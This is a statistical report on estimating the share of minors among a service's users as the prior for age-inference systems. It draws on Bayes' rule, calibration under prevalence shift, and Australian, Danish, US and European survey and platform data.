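# Estimating the Share of Minors Among a Service's Users as the Prior for Age Inference

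## What the share of minors does to an age estimate

Age inference means estimating whether a person is under a given age from their behaviour, text, voice or appearance, without checking a document. Much of the demand for it comes from law. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (Ma, Dumaru et al., 2026) lists some of the recent mandates: Australia has set a minimum age of 16 for social media, the United Kingdom requires age checks for pornography, Texas has passed a law requiring age checks in app stores, and California will require operating systems to pass on a user's age bracket by 2027. A passport would settle most cases, but many people don't have one to hand or don't want to upload it, so services turn to weaker signals such as a selfie or account history. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer et al., 2026) reserves "age estimation" for biometric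 evidence and "age inference" for behavioural traces, but this report uses "age inference" for both because the arithmetic is the same.

An age inference system can at most estimate the probability that a user is a minor. That probability depends as much on the share of minors among the people the system checks as on the evidence about the user. The share is called the prior, and the probability after taking the evidence into account is called the posterior.

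### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule that joins the two is simplest in odds. If a share is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), so that a share of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Bayes' rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a piece of evidence is among minors than among adults. For a check that either flags a user or does not, the ratio depends only on sensitivity, which is the proportion of minors the check flags, and specificity, which is the proportion of adults it leaves unflagged.

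Take an invented check that flags 80% of minors and 5% of adults. Its sensitivity is 80%, its specificity 95%, and a flag has a likelihood ratio of 80/5 = 16. On a service where 12% of users are minors, the prior odds are 12/88, or 0.136. Multiplying by 16 gives posterior odds of 2.18, which is a probability of 69%. Counting heads among 10,000 users leads to the same place:

| Share of minors | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Chance that a flagged user is a minor | Chance that an unflagged user is a minor |
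|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 200 | 488 | 29% | 0.5% |
| 12% | 960 | 440 | 69% | 2.8% |
| 40% | 3,200 | 300 | 91% | 12% |

With the same check, about seven in ten flagged users are adults when minors make up 2.5% of a service's users, but fewer than one in ten are adults when minors make up 40%. At the 40% share, about one in eight users who pass the check is still a minor (last column).

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, turned the rule round to ask how strong a check must be for its flags to deserve belief. If π is the prior and α the proportion of flags that should be correct, the check needs

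likelihood ratio ≥ α/(1 − α) × (1 − π)/π

With a prior of 10%, a flag must have a likelihood ratio of 9 to be right half the time and 81 to be right nine times in ten. With a prior of 5%, the ratios are 19 and 171, and with a prior of 1%, they are 99 and 891. Pollanen was writing about the tools that American courts use to predict violent re-arrest, whose likelihood ratios run from roughly 2 to 6, but the same algebra applies to age inference.

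Precision, the proportion of flags that are correct, therefore depends on both the check and the people it is applied to. A published precision holds only for the mix of people in the test set. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of under-18s in chatbot conversations, built around a large language model and tested on 1,665 dialogues in Chinese, 833 with a minor as the speaker and 832 with an adult. Precision was 93.6% and sensitivity 90.4%, which implies that the detector flagged about 6% of the adults and had a likelihood ratio a little under 15. The same detector would have a precision of about 67% on a service where 12% of speakers are minors, and about 27% where 2.5% are.

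Those projections assume that real speakers resemble those in the test dialogues. This is doubtful, and real conversations could be easier or harder to classify. The dialogues are synthetic, and the adult ones are deliberately hard, with speakers such as young adults with adolescent-sounding troubles and candidates for professional examinations. Ordinary adults may well be mistaken for minors less often. But the test dialogues also contain indirect clues to the speaker's stage of life, and many real conversations presumably contain none.

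A second detector's high precision depends partly on the large share of teenagers in its test set. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), an analysis of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, used a small language model to identify Reddit posts by 13- to 17-year-olds. On 1,000 posts, it had a precision of 95.4%, a sensitivity of 74.0%, an accuracy of 90.8% and a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 86.2%. These figures imply that teenagers wrote about 31% of the posts and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 1.6% of the rest. The resulting likelihood ratio of about 46 is strong, but if teenagers had written only 2.5% of the posts, precision would be little more than 50%.

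### A share of what?

The share of minors depends on whether persons, accounts, sessions or transactions are counted, and the results can be very different. If a service has 100 minors with two accounts each and 900 adults with one each, minors are 10% of the people and 18% of the accounts. If every minor also opens the service three times a day and every adult once, minors make up 25% of the sessions. The right share to use depends on what the system judges, so a system that judges sessions needs the share of sessions.

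A further difficulty is that more than one person may use an account, so the owner may be an adult while the current user is a minor. Lueks and colleagues list continuous operation among the advantages of behavioural inference, because it can detect a younger person using an account that an older person created.

Error rates also depend on the unit. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of language models that accept audio, using recordings of children. In one study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the speaker was over 13 for 28 children aged 5 to 10, three times under each of nine kinds of background noise. The model wrongly answered yes in 6.1% of its responses. It made this error at least once for 67.9% of the children, but in a majority of responses for none of them. The 67.9% figure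 matters most for a service that lets rejected users try again, while a service that pooled all 27 answers for each child could cite an error rate of zero. Combining a prior per person with an error rate per response does not give a meaningful posterior.

The age limit is also part of the definition. Ma and colleagues reviewed 85 publications on age assurance for children and found that 32 used a limit of 18, twenty used 13, seven used 21 and six used 16. A game whose players are 5% under 13 might easily be 40% under 18, and a prior based on the wrong limit would then be wrong by a factor of eight. Place and period are part of the definition too, because a share measured in one country during the school holidays is weak evidence about another country in term time.

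The prior should describe the people who reach the check, who may differ a good deal from the users as a whole. Zhang and colleagues use a separate component that calls their detector only when a request concerns the speaker's age, school stage or risk as a minor. The prior for that detector is the share of minors among the conversations that this component passes on, which could be quite different from the share among all the chatbot's users. Some users may also avoid the check. Lueks and colleagues point out that behavioural inference needs a history, which may encourage people to open short-lived accounts that end before the system has enough data.

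The share of minors also changes whenever one check sends people to another. Lueks and colleagues describe behavioural inference as a possible trigger for a stricter check, such as a face scan or a document. If the invented check above triggered a second check on a service with 12% minors, 69% of the people sent to the second check would be minors. This posterior from the first check is the prior for the second. Although 12% is correct for the service as a whole, an operator who kept using it at the second check would greatly underestimate the chance that a person there is a minor.

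### When one number is too little

A check that answers yes or no needs one number as its prior. Many systems instead estimate an age in years, and for them the share of minors leaves out too much. An estimate of 19 might come from a 16-year-old or from a 23-year-old, and which is likelier depends on how many there are of each. Bayes' rule has to run age by age:

P(age a, given the estimate) ∝ (share of people aged a) × P(the estimate, given age a)

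The probability that the person is a minor is the sum of these terms for all ages under the limit, divided by the sum for all ages. So the prior is now the whole age distribution. In practice, the shares of users at ages near the limit affect the result most, because few systems often mistake a 50-year-old for a 17-year-old.

The range of adult ages likely to trigger false alarms depends on the size of the model's errors. Lueks and colleagues cite 2024 tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which even the best facial age estimation algorithms were off by around three to five years on average for teenagers. With errors of that size, adults in their late teens and early twenties will account for a large part of the false alarms. If two services each have 12% minors, but one is popular with students and the other with pensioners, the same face model would produce far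 more false alarms on the first. A model's specificity is an average over the adults who use the service, so it varies from one service to another.

In the recordings of children aged 5 to 10, Stewart and colleagues found that the models' estimates mostly rose with true age (the correlation for Gemini was between 0.54 and 0.65) but bunched towards the middle of the range. Gemini's average error on the scripted clips was 1.5 years. Guessing seven for every child would have done better, with an average error of 1.1. An operator therefore cannot read an estimate from such a model as "this age, give or take a year or two". The term P(the estimate, given age a) has to be measured on people of known age before it can be soundly combined with the age distribution. At a shop till, where adults of 19 and 20 may be common among those checked, the whole calculation depends on this measurement.

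### The prior inside a trained model

Many systems output a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a finished posterior. The score already includes a prior that operators can't see.

A score is calibrated when it matches observed frequency, so that 70% of the users scored 0.7 are minors. Calibration is relative to a population, which for a trained classifier is its training data or a population with the same mix. Suppose developers train a model on equal numbers of minors and adults. A user whose evidence is equally common in both groups will score 0.5, because half of such users in the training data are minors. On a service where 2.5% of users are minors, the probability that this user is a minor is 2.5%.

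Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) state in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* that if scores are calibrated on a population, their average over that population equals the true share of positive cases. A calibrated model with a 50% prior therefore averages 0.5 on its training mix, whichever service later uses it.

The age mix in a training set usually reflects the collection method. In *On the Inference of Sociodemographics on Reddit*, Cinus, Monti and colleagues (2025) assembled about 400,000 Reddit users who had stated their age in a comment and divided them into an older group (56%) and a younger group (44%). The boundary between the groups was not the age of majority. The ratio describes people who announce their age on Reddit and may not match the ratio among all Reddit users.

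Replacing one prior with another is easy when both are known. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, give the formula, which in odds form is:

new odds = odds of the score × (new prior odds ÷ training prior odds)

Written as a probability, with s for the score, π₀ for the training prior and π for the new one:

new probability = s(π/π₀) ÷ [s(π/π₀) + (1 − s)(1 − π)/(1 − π₀)]

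If a model is trained on equal numbers of minors and adults, the training odds are 1, so the odds of its score equal the likelihood ratio. A score of 0.9 gives odds of 9. With a prior of 40%, the corrected probability that the user is a minor is 86%, and with a prior of 12% it is 55%. With a prior of 2.5% it is only 19%, so a user with the same score is probably an adult.

The formula assumes label shift, meaning that the share of minors has changed but the patterns the model uses to tell minors from adults are the same within each group. This assumption can fail when the ages of the adults change, as with the students and pensioners above, because the patterns among adults then change too. The formula also assumes that the scores were already calibrated, and Sipka and colleagues note that neural networks tend to be overconfident.

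Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested what happens when developers ignore a change in class frequencies. They trained networks on balanced data for 30 medical image tasks, then tested them on data in which the most common class outnumbered the rarest by up to ten to one. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance. The most popular fix, which divides the model's raw outputs by a single constant, was not enough. Adding an adjustable offset for each class and weighting the classes by their expected frequency kept the error close to zero. This method still worked when the researchers used slightly wrong frequencies, which is encouraging for services that have only a rough estimate of their share of minors.

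General-purpose language models are harder to correct because they were not trained for this task on a labelled set of minors and adults, so they have no training prior to divide out. Iqbal and colleagues studied models that return a probability for each of a list of options. As a substitute for the training prior, they averaged each model's own predictions on a set of examples and called the result the implicit prior. On one dataset of customer requests, this average was within 0.033 of the true class frequencies, on a scale where 1 is complete disagreement. On financial news it was off by 0.17 to 0.38, depending on the model. None of their tasks concerned age, but an operator who asks a chatbot model how likely it is that a user is under 18 will also get an answer that contains a prior nobody chose, and that prior may be far from any real share. Finding the implicit prior does not fully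 solve the problem because, as Iqbal and colleagues stress, a correct average does not make the individual scores correct.

Even replacing the prior perfectly makes the scores more accurate only as probabilities; they separate minors from adults no better than before. Pollanen proves that any rescaling that keeps people in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged at every corresponding cut-off. The operator also has to obtain the new prior, if necessary by estimating it from the model's own unlabelled scores.

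### False alarms, misses and the cut-off

To act on a probability, a service needs a cut-off. A lower one catches more minors and also stops more adults. Where to put it depends on how bad the service thinks each error is, and Godau and colleagues recommend the standard rule of minimising expected cost. For a minor-or-adult decision this means flagging a user when

probability of being a minor > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

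If missing a minor is four times as bad as stopping an adult, the cut-off is 20%. The law gives little guidance on this ratio. Stewart and colleagues found no regulation that specifies an acceptable error rate, so they set their own limits. At most 5% of answers could place a child over 13, and at most 1% could place a child over 18.

Suppose the operator applies the 20% cut-off to raw scores from the model trained half and half, on a service where 2.5% of users are minors. A user who scores 0.2 has a true probability of about 0.6% of being a minor. By stopping users at that score, the operator is in effect treating a missed minor as about 156 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than the intended four times. To keep the intended ratio, the operator would have to raise the cut-off on the raw score to about 0.91. The cut-off would be 0.65 if 12% of users were minors, and 0.27 if 40% were.

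A model can also underestimate the probability that a user is a minor. If its scores assume that 2.5% of users are minors, and it is moved to a service where 40% are, keeping its 20% cut-off would mean treating some users as adults when their true probability of being a minor was as high as 87%.

The usual tests do not detect this problem. Under label shift, sensitivity and specificity at a given cut-off stay the same when the share of minors changes, so an operator who reruns the validation set gets the same results as before. The number of flags may change, but that can have many causes. Detecting the problem requires the true ages of flagged and unflagged users, and a service that knew them would not need to infer age. Medical imaging has been slow to address the same problem, even though true labels are much easier to obtain there. Of 53 publications that used the same datasets as Godau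 and colleagues, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration. In Godau and colleagues' experiments, cut-offs tuned on development data did not carry over to data with different class frequencies, while recalibrating to the new frequencies reduced expected cost by 25% on average.

Other faults in a system can do more harm than a wrong prior, however. Iqbal and colleagues concluded that, for the models they tested, changes in class frequency did less harm than the miscalibration that was already present. But their main tests used moderate shifts centred on the original mix, and going from a half-and-half training set to a service with 2.5% minors is a larger shift.

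A service faces a similar choice between errors when a model refuses to answer. When Stewart and colleagues gave six-second clips of pupils aged roughly 8 to 11 to GPT-4o Audio Preview, an OpenAI model since retired, 42.5% of its valid answers placed the child over 13. If a service treated every refusal or failed response as a sign of a child, the error rate would drop to 14.7%. If it treated them as adults, the rate would rise to 80.1%. The recordings contained no adults, so we don't know how many adults the first policy would stop.

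### The thin public evidence on age inference

That gap is typical. Lueks and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that "no clear data exists on the effectiveness of age inference." They doubted that behaviour would often distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. They rated the assurance from inference as low, but their summary table lists it as low to medium, an inconsistency that may reflect the lack of data.

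The review by Ma and colleagues covers 85 publications from 2020 to February 2026. Accuracy, error and fairness came up as a concern in 25 of them (29%), rights and access in 52, and privacy in 46. Limits of evaluation appeared as an unresolved problem in 38 (45%). These counts don't measure the quality of the work. What the publications left out matters more for the prior. Ma and colleagues traced 251 age-assurance processes through four steps: the evidence, its evaluation, the resulting claim about age, and the decision that followed. They found all four specified in 63% of the processes. The decision was most often missing, and without it a reader can hardly tell what consequences an error would have or where a sensible cut-off would lie.

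The newer experiments fill some of the gap. Stewart and colleagues measured how often models miss children, but their sample included no adults, so it can't provide a false-alarm rate or a likelihood ratio. Zhang and colleagues measured both kinds of error, but on synthetic dialogues. Godau, Iqbal and their colleagues studied the damage a wrong prior does, using medical images and short texts. None of these studies measured the size of that effect in a working age-inference system.

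## Surveys of children and parents

The most direct way to estimate the share of minors is to ask a sample of people how old they are and which services they use. The ages are likely to be more reliable than those in a company's records, which mostly rely on the birth date a user typed in. Researchers usually recruit children through their parents, who have little reason to misstate a child's age. But turning the answers into a share of users takes several more steps, where most of the difficulties arise.

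### From answers to a share

Let N(a) be the number of people aged a in a country, and u(a) the proportion of them who use a service. The service then has N(a) × u(a) users of that age, and

share of minors = [sum of N(a) × u(a) over ages under the limit] ÷ [sum of N(a) × u(a) over all ages]

The population figures come from a census and the proportions from surveys. A survey of children provides only the numerator of the fraction, because the denominator also includes adults.

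The definition of a user can greatly change the numerator, the number of minors who use a service. *Behind the screen* (2025), a report by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, uses a nationally representative online survey that the regulator ran in September 2024. The survey covered 1,504 children aged 8 to 15, including 1,049 aged 8 to 12. It asked about eight services (Discord, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, Snapchat, TikTok, Twitch and YouTube), all with a minimum age of 13, although YouTube lets younger children use an account linked to a parent's. Among the 8- to 12-year-olds, 80% had used at least one of the eight since January. The 2021 census counted 1,596,302 Australians of that age, which gives an estimate of about 1.3 million users.

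The proportion falls to 44% if YouTube is excluded. Only 36% of the children who had used any of the eight services had their own account, which is 29% of all children in the age group. The eSafety Commissioner's *Children and social media*, a summary of the same survey, gives a higher figure of 84% because it also counts messaging services.

| Who counts as a user | Proportion of 8- to 12-year-olds | Number of children |
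|---|---|---|
| Used one of the eight services or a messaging service | 84% | 1.34 million |
| Used one of the eight services | 80% | 1.28 million |
| Used one of the seven services other than YouTube | 44% | 0.70 million |
| Had their own account on one of the eight services | 29% | 0.46 million |

The last row is the one to use for an age-inference system that estimates the age of each account's owner. It leaves out most of the children who should be detected by a system that estimates the user's age in each session. Of the children who had used any of the eight services, 54% had used a parent's or carer's account and 27% had used a service without an account.

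The averages also don't show how steeply account ownership rises with age. Multiplying the regulator's figures for each year of age shows that about 12% of 8-year-olds had their own account, compared with 63% of 12-year-olds. If the year groups are equal in size, 12-year-olds make up about 43% of all account holders aged 8 to 12. This makes age inference more difficult, because 12-year-olds are much harder than 8-year-olds to distinguish from permitted 13-year-olds.

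### Finding a matching total

The 80% figure can't be turned into a prior, because it covers eight services and no operator runs all of them. A prior is calculated from the users of a single service, both children and adults. The eSafety Commissioner also asked the companies for their average number of monthly active users in Australia. The companies' age breakdowns depend on what users declared, but their totals do not, so a total can serve as the denominator.

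| Service | 8- to 12-year-olds who used it | Users aged 8 to 12 with their own account | Estimated account holders aged 8 to 12 | Monthly users of all ages | Estimated share aged 8 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 8% | 78% | 100,000 | 3.0 million | 3.3% |
| Snapchat | 19% | 67% | 203,000 | 8.3 million | 2.4% |
| TikTok | 31% | 37% | 183,000 | 9.7 million | 1.9% |
| YouTube | 68% | 19% | 206,000 | 25.5 million | 0.8% |
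| Instagram | 13% | 51% | 106,000 | 19.4 million | 0.5% |
| Facebook | 12% | 54% | 103,000 | 19.7 million | 0.5% |

These shares are rough, but they are low enough to affect how far a flag can be trusted. At Snapchat's 2.4%, about seven in ten flags from the hypothetical check in the previous section would be wrong.

Australia's newer limit of 16 also covers 13- to 15-year-olds. In the survey, 63% of them had used Snapchat, and 95% of those users had their own account. If these year groups are about as large as the younger ones, they add about 573,000 account holders under the limit, and the share of Snapchat's users under the limit rises to about 9%. If the same check were equally accurate at the new limit, about 62% of its flags would be correct.

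The numerator and denominator still don't match exactly, because the survey counted children while the companies mostly counted logged-in accounts. YouTube's 25.5 million monthly users nearly equal Australia's entire population of about 27 million, so the total probably counts many people more than once. If adults are more likely than children to have several accounts, the table understates the share of minors among the people using a service. Counting every child who had used YouTube, with or without an account, would raise its share from 0.8% to 4.3%, but the numerator would then include children who never logged in, while the denominator excludes such users.

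The periods differ too. A child who opened Snapchat once, in February, counts as having used it since January but not as an active user in July. For the six services in the table, only 1% to 3% of child users said they had stopped using the service, so children who quit probably have little effect on the estimates. The survey didn't measure how many children used a service only occasionally, and these children would make the estimated shares too high.

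### Estimates for whole platforms

The cleanest solution is to estimate the numbers of children and adults in the same way. Raffoul, Ward and colleagues made an early attempt at this for six platforms in the United States in *Social media platforms generate billions of dollars in revenue from U.S. youth* (2023). To estimate how much advertising revenue came from young people, they first had to estimate how many young people used each platform.

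Raffoul and colleagues started from census populations and two surveys, one of children aged 8 to 18 by the non-profit Common Sense Media and one of 1,502 adults by the Pew Research Center. They added estimates of users and revenue from eMarketer, a market research company. The surveys reported results for broad age groups, so the researchers fitted smooth curves to get a rate for each single year of age. They then ran a simulation that varied the rates within their sampling error, kept the 100 sets of values that fitted the data best, and reported the average and the range.

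For 2022, this gave Snapchat 2.9 million American users under 13 and 15.1 million aged 13 to 17. TikTok had 3.0 million and 15.9 million. YouTube had 31.4 million users under 13, more than its 18.3 million aged 13 to 17.

The YouTube figure is the weakest. The child survey began at age 8, so the model had to extend its curve to children under 8. The survey also reported online video as a single category, and the model used the number of children who said they watched every day to estimate the number of YouTube users.

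The ranges that Raffoul and colleagues report are too narrow to reflect the uncertainty in their estimates. Their estimate for Facebook users under 18 runs from 9.87 to 9.94 million, a spread of less than 1%, but the child survey had a sampling error of 3.2 percentage points, and the error in the Pew survey was 7.3 points for adults under 30. The 100 best fits all rely on the same inputs, so an error in those inputs would not widen the range. The average for Facebook users under 13 also seems to be misprinted. It appears as 2,757,000, which is below the bottom of its own range, while 2,857,000 would fit both the range and the published total for under-18s.

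The Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs' *How much do big tech platforms make on Danish children?* (2025) applies a similar method to better data. Copenhagen Economics, the consultancy that did the work, had survey answers from 3,445 smartphone owners aged 8 to 25, with between 146 and 244 people at each year of age. It therefore had a separate rate for each year of childhood, based on use in the past month:

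| Age | Snapchat | TikTok | Instagram | Facebook | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| 10 | 47% | 16% | 6% | 0% | 86% |
| 12 | 84% | 51% | 39% | 13% | 83% |
| 14 | 91% | 71% | 80% | 49% | 83% |
| 17 | 93% | 72% | 91% | 77% | 84% |

With usage rates for each year of age, an operator who knows only the share of under-18s on a service could estimate the share under a lower age limit. If all year groups are the same size, under-13s make up about 21% of TikTok's Danish users aged 8 to 17, 34% of Snapchat's and 49% of YouTube's. The Danish government has proposed a limit of 15, and under-15s make up about 50%, 60% and 69% of the same groups.

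The sample creates a problem at the youngest ages because Copenhagen Economics multiplied the rates among smartphone owners by the whole population of each age, including children without a phone. If half of 9-year-olds had a phone and the others never used Snapchat, the true rate would be 12%, not the study's 24%. But the consultancy points out that its survey missed some younger children who use tablets or a parent's phone. The study also left out platforms that too few children of an age reported using, so a zero doesn't mean that no children of that age used the platform.

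For people over 25, Copenhagen Economics used figures from Statistics Denmark on use in the past year. It assumed that hardly anyone had used a platform in the past year but not in the past month. If this is wrong, the estimate includes too many adults and the share of minors comes out too low. The error in the Australian calculation runs in the opposite direction. Copenhagen Economics removed part of the error by shifting the adult curve to meet the younger one at age 25, but this makes the estimate for every adult age depend on the answers of at most 244 people aged 25.

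The Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs publishes shares of screen time rather than shares of users. The American revenue shares can also be used as shares of screen time, because Raffoul and colleagues assumed that a minute of use earned the same revenue at every age.

| Platform | Minors' share of minutes, United States, ages 0 to 17, 2022 | Minors' share of minutes, Denmark, ages 8 to 17, 2024 |
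|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 41% | 39% |
| TikTok | 35% | 43% |
| YouTube | 27% | 34% |
| Instagram | 16% | 12% |
| Facebook | 2% | 5% |

Using 43% as the share of minors among TikTok's Danish users would be a mistake, because it is their share of the minutes spent on the service. If the average child spent twice as long on TikTok as the average adult, minors would make up only 27% of users. For a system that checks moments of use at random, such as one that samples live video, 43% is the better prior.

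Including children under 8 can change these shares considerably. In a second calculation, Copenhagen Economics extended the YouTube estimate to these children using American figures on how use varies with age. This raised minors' share of YouTube's minutes from 34% to 44%, an increase not based on any Danish data about children under 8. For Snapchat, extending the trend among 8- to 11-year-olds to age 7 gave a negative number of users, which the consultancy replaced with zero.

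### Borrowing a rate from another country

Few countries have a study like the Danish one, but borrowing rates from abroad is risky because they can differ widely between countries. A simple average of the Danish rates for ages 8 to 12 gives 47% for Snapchat, 19% for TikTok and 3% for Facebook. The Australian rates for the same ages were 19%, 31% and 12%. The Australian survey covered a longer period and included children without phones, but these differences can explain only some of the gap. A longer period should raise every rate, yet Snapchat's was far lower in Australia.

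The largest recent survey of European children is by EU Kids Online, a research network that has studied children's internet use since 2006. The network ran earlier waves in 2010 and 2018 (Staksrud, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2026, *European children's use and understanding of generative AI*). For the latest wave, it surveyed children in 19 countries between April 2025 and April 2026. EU Kids Online's *European children's use, views and worries on age bans on social media* uses answers from 29,169 children aged 9 to 16. In the six countries with figures on social media profiles, 34% of 9- to 11-year-olds had a profile, as did 70% of 12- to 14-year-olds and 89% of 15- to 16-year-olds.

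These figures confirm that many children have profiles before they are 13, but they can't provide a prior for an age limit of 13. The middle group combines 12-year-olds, who are under the limit, with 13- and 14-year-olds, who are not. The figures also cover profiles on any social network, so they reveal little about how many children use a particular one. And the survey included no adults, so it can't be used to calculate children's share of all users.

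The youngest group is also difficult to compare with Australia. The Australian figures imply that about 24% of 9- to 11-year-olds had their own account, ten points below the European figure. Some of the gap may be due to the mix of ages in the European group. The full comparative report by EU Kids Online (2026) covers 28,465 children aged 10 to 16, only 704 fewer than the sample that starts at 9. If both reports use the same data, the survey included few 9-year-olds, and the "9 to 11" group may be mostly 10- and 11-year-olds. The Australian figure for those two ages is about 28%.

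Elisabeth Staksrud, who coordinates the network, warned that European averages "can hide substantial national variation". The full report's summary gives no national rates of profile ownership, but the share of children who reported seeing hateful messages at least monthly ranged from 15% in Ireland to 40% in Serbia. If platform use varied as much, a European average would be a poor prior for any one country.

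### Parents, hidden accounts and small groups

All these estimates depend on children telling the truth, and a survey of under-age use asks them to admit to breaking a rule. Researchers normally need consent from the child and from a parent or carer, and the eSafety Commissioner obtained both. Parents who refuse may differ from those who agree, but the direction of any bias is hard to predict. A survey would overestimate under-age use if strict parents refused because they dislike the subject, and underestimate it if parents who helped a child open an account refused out of guilt.

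A parent may also sit beside the child during the survey, since an 8-year-old may need help with a ten-minute online questionnaire. A child with a secret TikTok account then has good reason not to mention it. Of the 306 children aged 8 to 12 who reported having an account in the Australian survey, 10% said their parents didn't know about at least one. The true proportion could well be higher, since children with secret accounts are the most likely to deny having any.

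About 31 children in the survey admitted to having a hidden account. If only half of the children with a hidden account admitted it, and the rest said they had no account at all, the proportion with their own account would be 32% rather than 29%. If only a quarter admitted it, the proportion would be 38%. An error of three to nine points matters, but it is smaller than the gap between counting everyone who used a service and counting only account holders.

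Most under-age accounts are probably not secret from parents. In the same survey, 77% of the account holders aged 8 to 12 had help setting up at least one account, and 88% of those had help from a parent or carer. A parent who entered the false birth date knows about the account but may not admit it to a government regulator.

Other errors would instead inflate the figure for YouTube. The eSafety Commissioner notes that children may have confused YouTube with YouTube Kids, a separate app for younger children, or may have been thinking of videos they watched in class. This is another reason to look at the 44% as well as the 80%.

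Estimates for a single platform can rest on very few children. A simple random sample of 1,049 children would give the 80% figure a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. But only 79 children in the sample had used Discord, so the proportion of those with their own account, 78%, has a margin of about nine points. The estimate of 100,000 Discord account holders aged 8 to 12 could easily be 70,000 or 120,000, even if every child answered truthfully. For Reddit and Twitch, which only 3% of the children had used, the regulator did not publish the proportion with an account because the groups were smaller than 50. A smaller service, such as a niche game or a new chatbot, might not appear in a national survey.

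### Asking indirectly

Survey researchers can estimate how common a sensitive behaviour is without learning whether any particular person has done it. In a list experiment, they randomly split the sample in half. One half sees a list of, say, four harmless statements ("I have a pet", "I walk to school"), and the other half sees the same list plus the sensitive one, "I have my own TikTok account". Each child reports only how many statements are true, so a parent looking over the child's shoulder would see only a number. If the first half averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30% of the children have an account.

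This privacy greatly reduces precision, because the harmless statements add random variation. With the 1,049 Australian children, a list experiment with four harmless statements, each true for half of the children, would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. A direct question about having an account has a margin of less than three. A list experiment would need roughly twenty times as many children to match that.

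Randomized response is more efficient. The child rolls a die in private, says "yes" after a one, says "no" after a six, and answers truthfully after any other number. A "yes" therefore proves nothing about the child who gives it. If p is the true proportion, the expected proportion of "yes" answers is

1/6 + (4/6) × p

so p = 1.5 × (proportion of "yes" answers − 1/6). If 36% say "yes", the estimate is 29%. The margin of error with 1,049 children is about 4.4 points, which is acceptable for a national figure but poor for a single platform or year of age.

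No published survey appears to have used either method to measure under-age use of an online service. Both are difficult to use with children. An 8-year-old may not follow the rules, and a child without an account may refuse to say "yes" just because a die came up one. Such refusals would bias the estimate downwards. A trial with 11- and 12-year-olds, who hold most of the under-age accounts in the Australian survey, would be more realistic. Researchers could ask one random group the direct question and another the indirect one, and the difference between the results would estimate how many children hide their accounts.

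Even a successful trial would address only concealment. It would not reach children under 8 or children whose parents refused consent, and it would not provide a matching count of adults.

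## Birth dates that users declare

Most services ask every new user for a date of birth, so they can count minors and adults from the same database, whereas surveys rarely count the two groups in the same way. The records cover every account, so there is no sampling error. However, the declared age, meaning the age implied by the date a user typed in, may be false.

### What the records show

When the eSafety Commissioner asked the eight services for their monthly users in Australia, it also requested separate counts for ages 13 to 15 and 16 to 17. Seven services supplied them, as averages for January to July 2024. Dividing the number aged 13 to 17 by the total gives the declared share of minors:

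| Service | Monthly users | Declared 13 to 15 | Declared 16 to 17 | Declared share aged 13 to 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 8.3 million | 439,000 | 595,000 | 12.4% |
| Discord | 3.0 million | 99,000 | 124,000 | 7.4% |
| Instagram | 19.4 million | 351,000 | 738,000 | 5.6% |
| TikTok | 9.7 million | 200,000 | 323,000 | 5.4% |
| Twitch | 0.9 million | 13,000 | 11,000 | 2.6% |
| YouTube | 25.5 million | 326,000 | 318,000 | 2.5% |
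| Facebook | 19.7 million | 153,000 | 302,000 | 2.3% |

Discord, Facebook and Instagram took ages from the birth dates that users gave at sign-up. Snapchat used birth dates that users gave at sign-up or later. TikTok, Twitch and YouTube also accepted a declared date at sign-up without checking it, so their counts are probably based on declared ages too.

The services defined "active" differently. Snapchat counted anyone who opened the app at least once in the month, and Facebook and Instagram counted anyone who had visited in the past 30 days. Discord counted anyone who did something such as send a message or start a call, with no minimum time. Twitch required five minutes of viewing. Its total also included people without an account, but its age bands did not, so its 2.6% is too low even as a share of declared ages.

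Reddit reported 3.7 million monthly users but no ages, because it doesn't ask for a date of birth. It told the regulator that outside research had found that most of its users were over 18. That statement is too vague to give an estimate of the share of minors, because it would be true whether they made up 5% of users or 45%.

### Who is missing

None of these counts has a row for children under 13. At sign-up, most of the services used what the industry calls a neutral age gate, which asks for a date of birth without mentioning the minimum age. On Facebook and Instagram, a date that made the user younger than 13 produced a generic error message, and two such attempts in a row blocked registration for 12 hours. A 10-year-old can therefore get an account only by declaring an age of 13 or more. YouTube's parent-linked accounts are a partial exception, but its counts of minors also start at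 13.

The regulator's survey of children provides a rough check on the 13-to-15 band. If these year groups are as large as the younger ones, about 958,000 Australians are aged 13 to 15. The survey's rates of use and account ownership then give the number of account holders:

| Service | Account holders aged 13 to 15, from the survey | Monthly users declared as 13 to 15 | Declared users as a proportion of the survey estimate |
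|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 573,000 | 439,000 | 77% |
| TikTok | 517,000 | 200,000 | 39% |
| Instagram | 493,000 | 351,000 | 71% |
| Facebook | 361,000 | 153,000 | 42% |
| YouTube | 343,000 | 326,000 | 95% |
| Discord | 238,000 | 99,000 | 41% |

Some of the missing teenagers have probably declared an older age. Others may have an account but seldom open it, so they appear in the survey's count but in few of the monthly counts.

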